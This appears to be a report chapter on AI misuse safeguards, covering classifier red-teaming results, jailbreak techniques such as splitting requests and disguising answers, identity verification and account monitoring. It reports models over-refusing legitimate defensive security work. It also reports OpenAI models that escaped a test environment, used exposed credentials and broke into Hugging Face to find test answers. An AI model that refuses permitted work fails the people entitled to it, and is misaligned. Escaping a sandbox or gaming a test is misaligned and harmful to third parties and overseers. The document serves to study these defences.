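These results are evidence that new examples protect against close variants of a known attack, but they are much weaker evidence about unrelated attacks or an attacker who studies the updated guard. Peng and colleagues planned the modified attacks in advance, for example by replacing one encoding with another. They also assumed that the developer could recognise successful attacks afterwards, but a developer can't respond to an attack that nobody notices.

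### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, like its biology classifier, learn from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, called a constitution. Language models generate training examples from the list, then translate, paraphrase and disguise them. Because the examples come from the list, staff can cover a new danger by changing it. In the original design, one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as the model generates it, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

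*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty that tested a prototype. About 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part. The bounty offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, judged on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The programme paid $95,000 for partial successes and survey responses.

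The prototype was far too strict for public use, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts, it blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. The attempts used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, so this is good evidence that the protection generalised. But the bounty hunters had attacked the prototype, not the improved version.

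Later testers found universal jailbreaks against a practical version of the original design. Some jailbreaks split a harmful request into pieces, and others disguised the model's answer so that a classifier given only the answer could not interpret it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a replacement that evaluates each answer together with the request. It also reports tests of a two-stage cascade of classifiers and a final version that adds a probe.

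The table gives the results. A high-risk flaw let an attacker answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
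| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version uses much less compute, and its refusal rate is low enough for everyday use. The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours red teaming the final version and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. At the original design's rate, they would have expected about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries. If flaws turned up at random at that rate, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and bounty terms also changed between some of the tests.

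The results also depend on who takes part. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools. Bounties are still a useful source of new attacks for retraining.

The refusal rates are averages over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with dangerous science. Chemists and biologists probably face more mistaken blocks than average. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary ones.

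### The first victims

An update protects only the people attackers target after it is deployed. Suppose 20 criminals a day succeed with a new jailbreak, and the developer takes three days to notice and two more to deploy a new classifier. By then the jailbreak has worked 100 times, however good the new classifier is. The developer cannot take back the model's answers, and the criminals can share them.

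Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. Rapid response is more useful when an attacker needs many answers, because the developer may intervene before the attacker finishes. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

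That calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult. In the bounty programme, the hardest question had four successful reports and the easiest had more than 30. A jailbreak that works for one step may also work for the next, which would make the real chance higher than 0.6%.

Automated attacks leave developers less time to respond. Google described a mass theft of login details that AI agents completed in under six hours. A developer would need to suspend the account or block the activity within hours to interrupt such an attack, since retraining the model might take too long.

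### What blocking costs defenders

People who investigate attacks have to handle malicious code and commands, and a classifier that reads only the text may block their requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help with 12.2% of the prompts, although all the work was legitimate. The rate was 43.8% for prompts about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for prompts about analysing malware.

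Students were refused 21.8% of the time when they mentioned their permission or defensive role, compared with 11.6% when they didn't, though the prompts may have differed in other ways too. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused prompts and tried again, the rate fell to 13.7%, but some of the drop could come from retrying alone.

This appears to conflict with the Cisco Talos logs, in which a claim of permission was often enough to get help. Both findings can be true, because a refusal rate of 21.8% means the models helped with most requests, and a persistent attacker can ask again. The models in the competition study were also older than many in use by 2026.

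In a more serious case in July 2026, automated agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company did not name the commercial models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

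The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers. Hugging Face therefore faced restrictions that did not apply to the models.

Cisco Talos's *The safety penalty* treats the case as a warning about dependence on commercial models. It argues that attackers can choose models with few restrictions while defenders lose time to refusals, and recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep an alternative model ready. It reports that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, but gives neither the length of the delay nor any refusal rates of its own. The attackers' advantage is also only partial, since many of those in Talos's own logs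 used commercial models.

Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare a model they can run themselves, but said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A private model also kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that teams planning to use a commercial model should test it on real malicious files before an emergency.

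### Checking who is asking

Identity checks give a system information that the wording of a request cannot. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that in April OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often than the standard model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a move from restricting models towards verifying users. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme after the July attack.

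Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Since October, approved users have been able to get fewer restrictions at three levels:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response and malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
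| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to show government identification and may require them to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations must provide registration details and confirm that they meet security requirements. For Red Team Access, some applicants must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. The program forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other uses at every access level.

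Such checks could greatly reduce the error in the earlier example of 1,000 identical server requests. If 900 of the 990 owners and 1 of the 10 intruders pass verification, and the system helps only verified users, its false negative rate is 10% and its false positive rate is about 9%. The two rates add up to about 19%, whereas with text alone they always added up to 100%.

These figures are invented. Anthropic publishes the programme's requirements but does not say how much misuse they prevent. A useful evaluation would compare misuse by verified and unverified accounts, have red teamers try to obtain approval with false documents, and count how many legitimate applicants the programme rejects.

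Verifying users' identities does not prevent all misuse, because a qualified tester can still attack a system without its owner's consent, and a criminal can take over an approved account. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their access keys at least every seven days and plans to stop allowing these keys in December 2026. These measures would make a stolen key less useful but would not prevent every account takeover.

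Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although Red Team decisions were taking longer in October. The attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so a company that applied only after discovering such an attack could get access too late. Approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

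Another approach gives people the results of a powerful model without letting them write its prompts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. Users cannot ask the scanner to write an exploit, but a list of flaws in someone else's code would also help an attacker, so the approach partly depends on checking that customers own the code they submit.

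### Monitoring an account over time

An attacker can split a job into requests that each look ordinary, but monitoring the whole account may reveal a pattern. Suppose one kind of request is 1.2 times as common among attackers as among legitimate users. One such request is very weak evidence, but if the requests are independent, 50 of them are about 9,100 times (1.2^50) as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate user. Even if only 1 in 1,000 users were an attacker, an account with that history would have about a 90% chance of belonging to one.

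The calculation overstates the evidence because real requests are not independent. Someone working on a legitimate security project may send 50 similar requests for the same reason. A monitor would need to examine how the requests fit together, for example whether the user moves from scanning a system to copying its data, and whether the targets belong to the approved organisation.

The developer also needs to keep records of past sessions to recognise a job split across them. Anthropic normally requires data retention for its verification programme so that it can monitor misuse, but it makes exceptions for some organisations. These exceptions give those customers more privacy but leave Anthropic with less information for recognising such jobs.

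Anthropic's bans of 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity show that developers can identify some attackers, but not what share escape detection or how much harm they do before a ban. To measure this, testers could split harmless simulated attacks across sessions and record how much of each attack they complete before the developer intervenes. They should repeat the test with several accounts, because attackers can also split work across accounts. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other online services, which suggests that automated attackers can also find other people's accounts to use.
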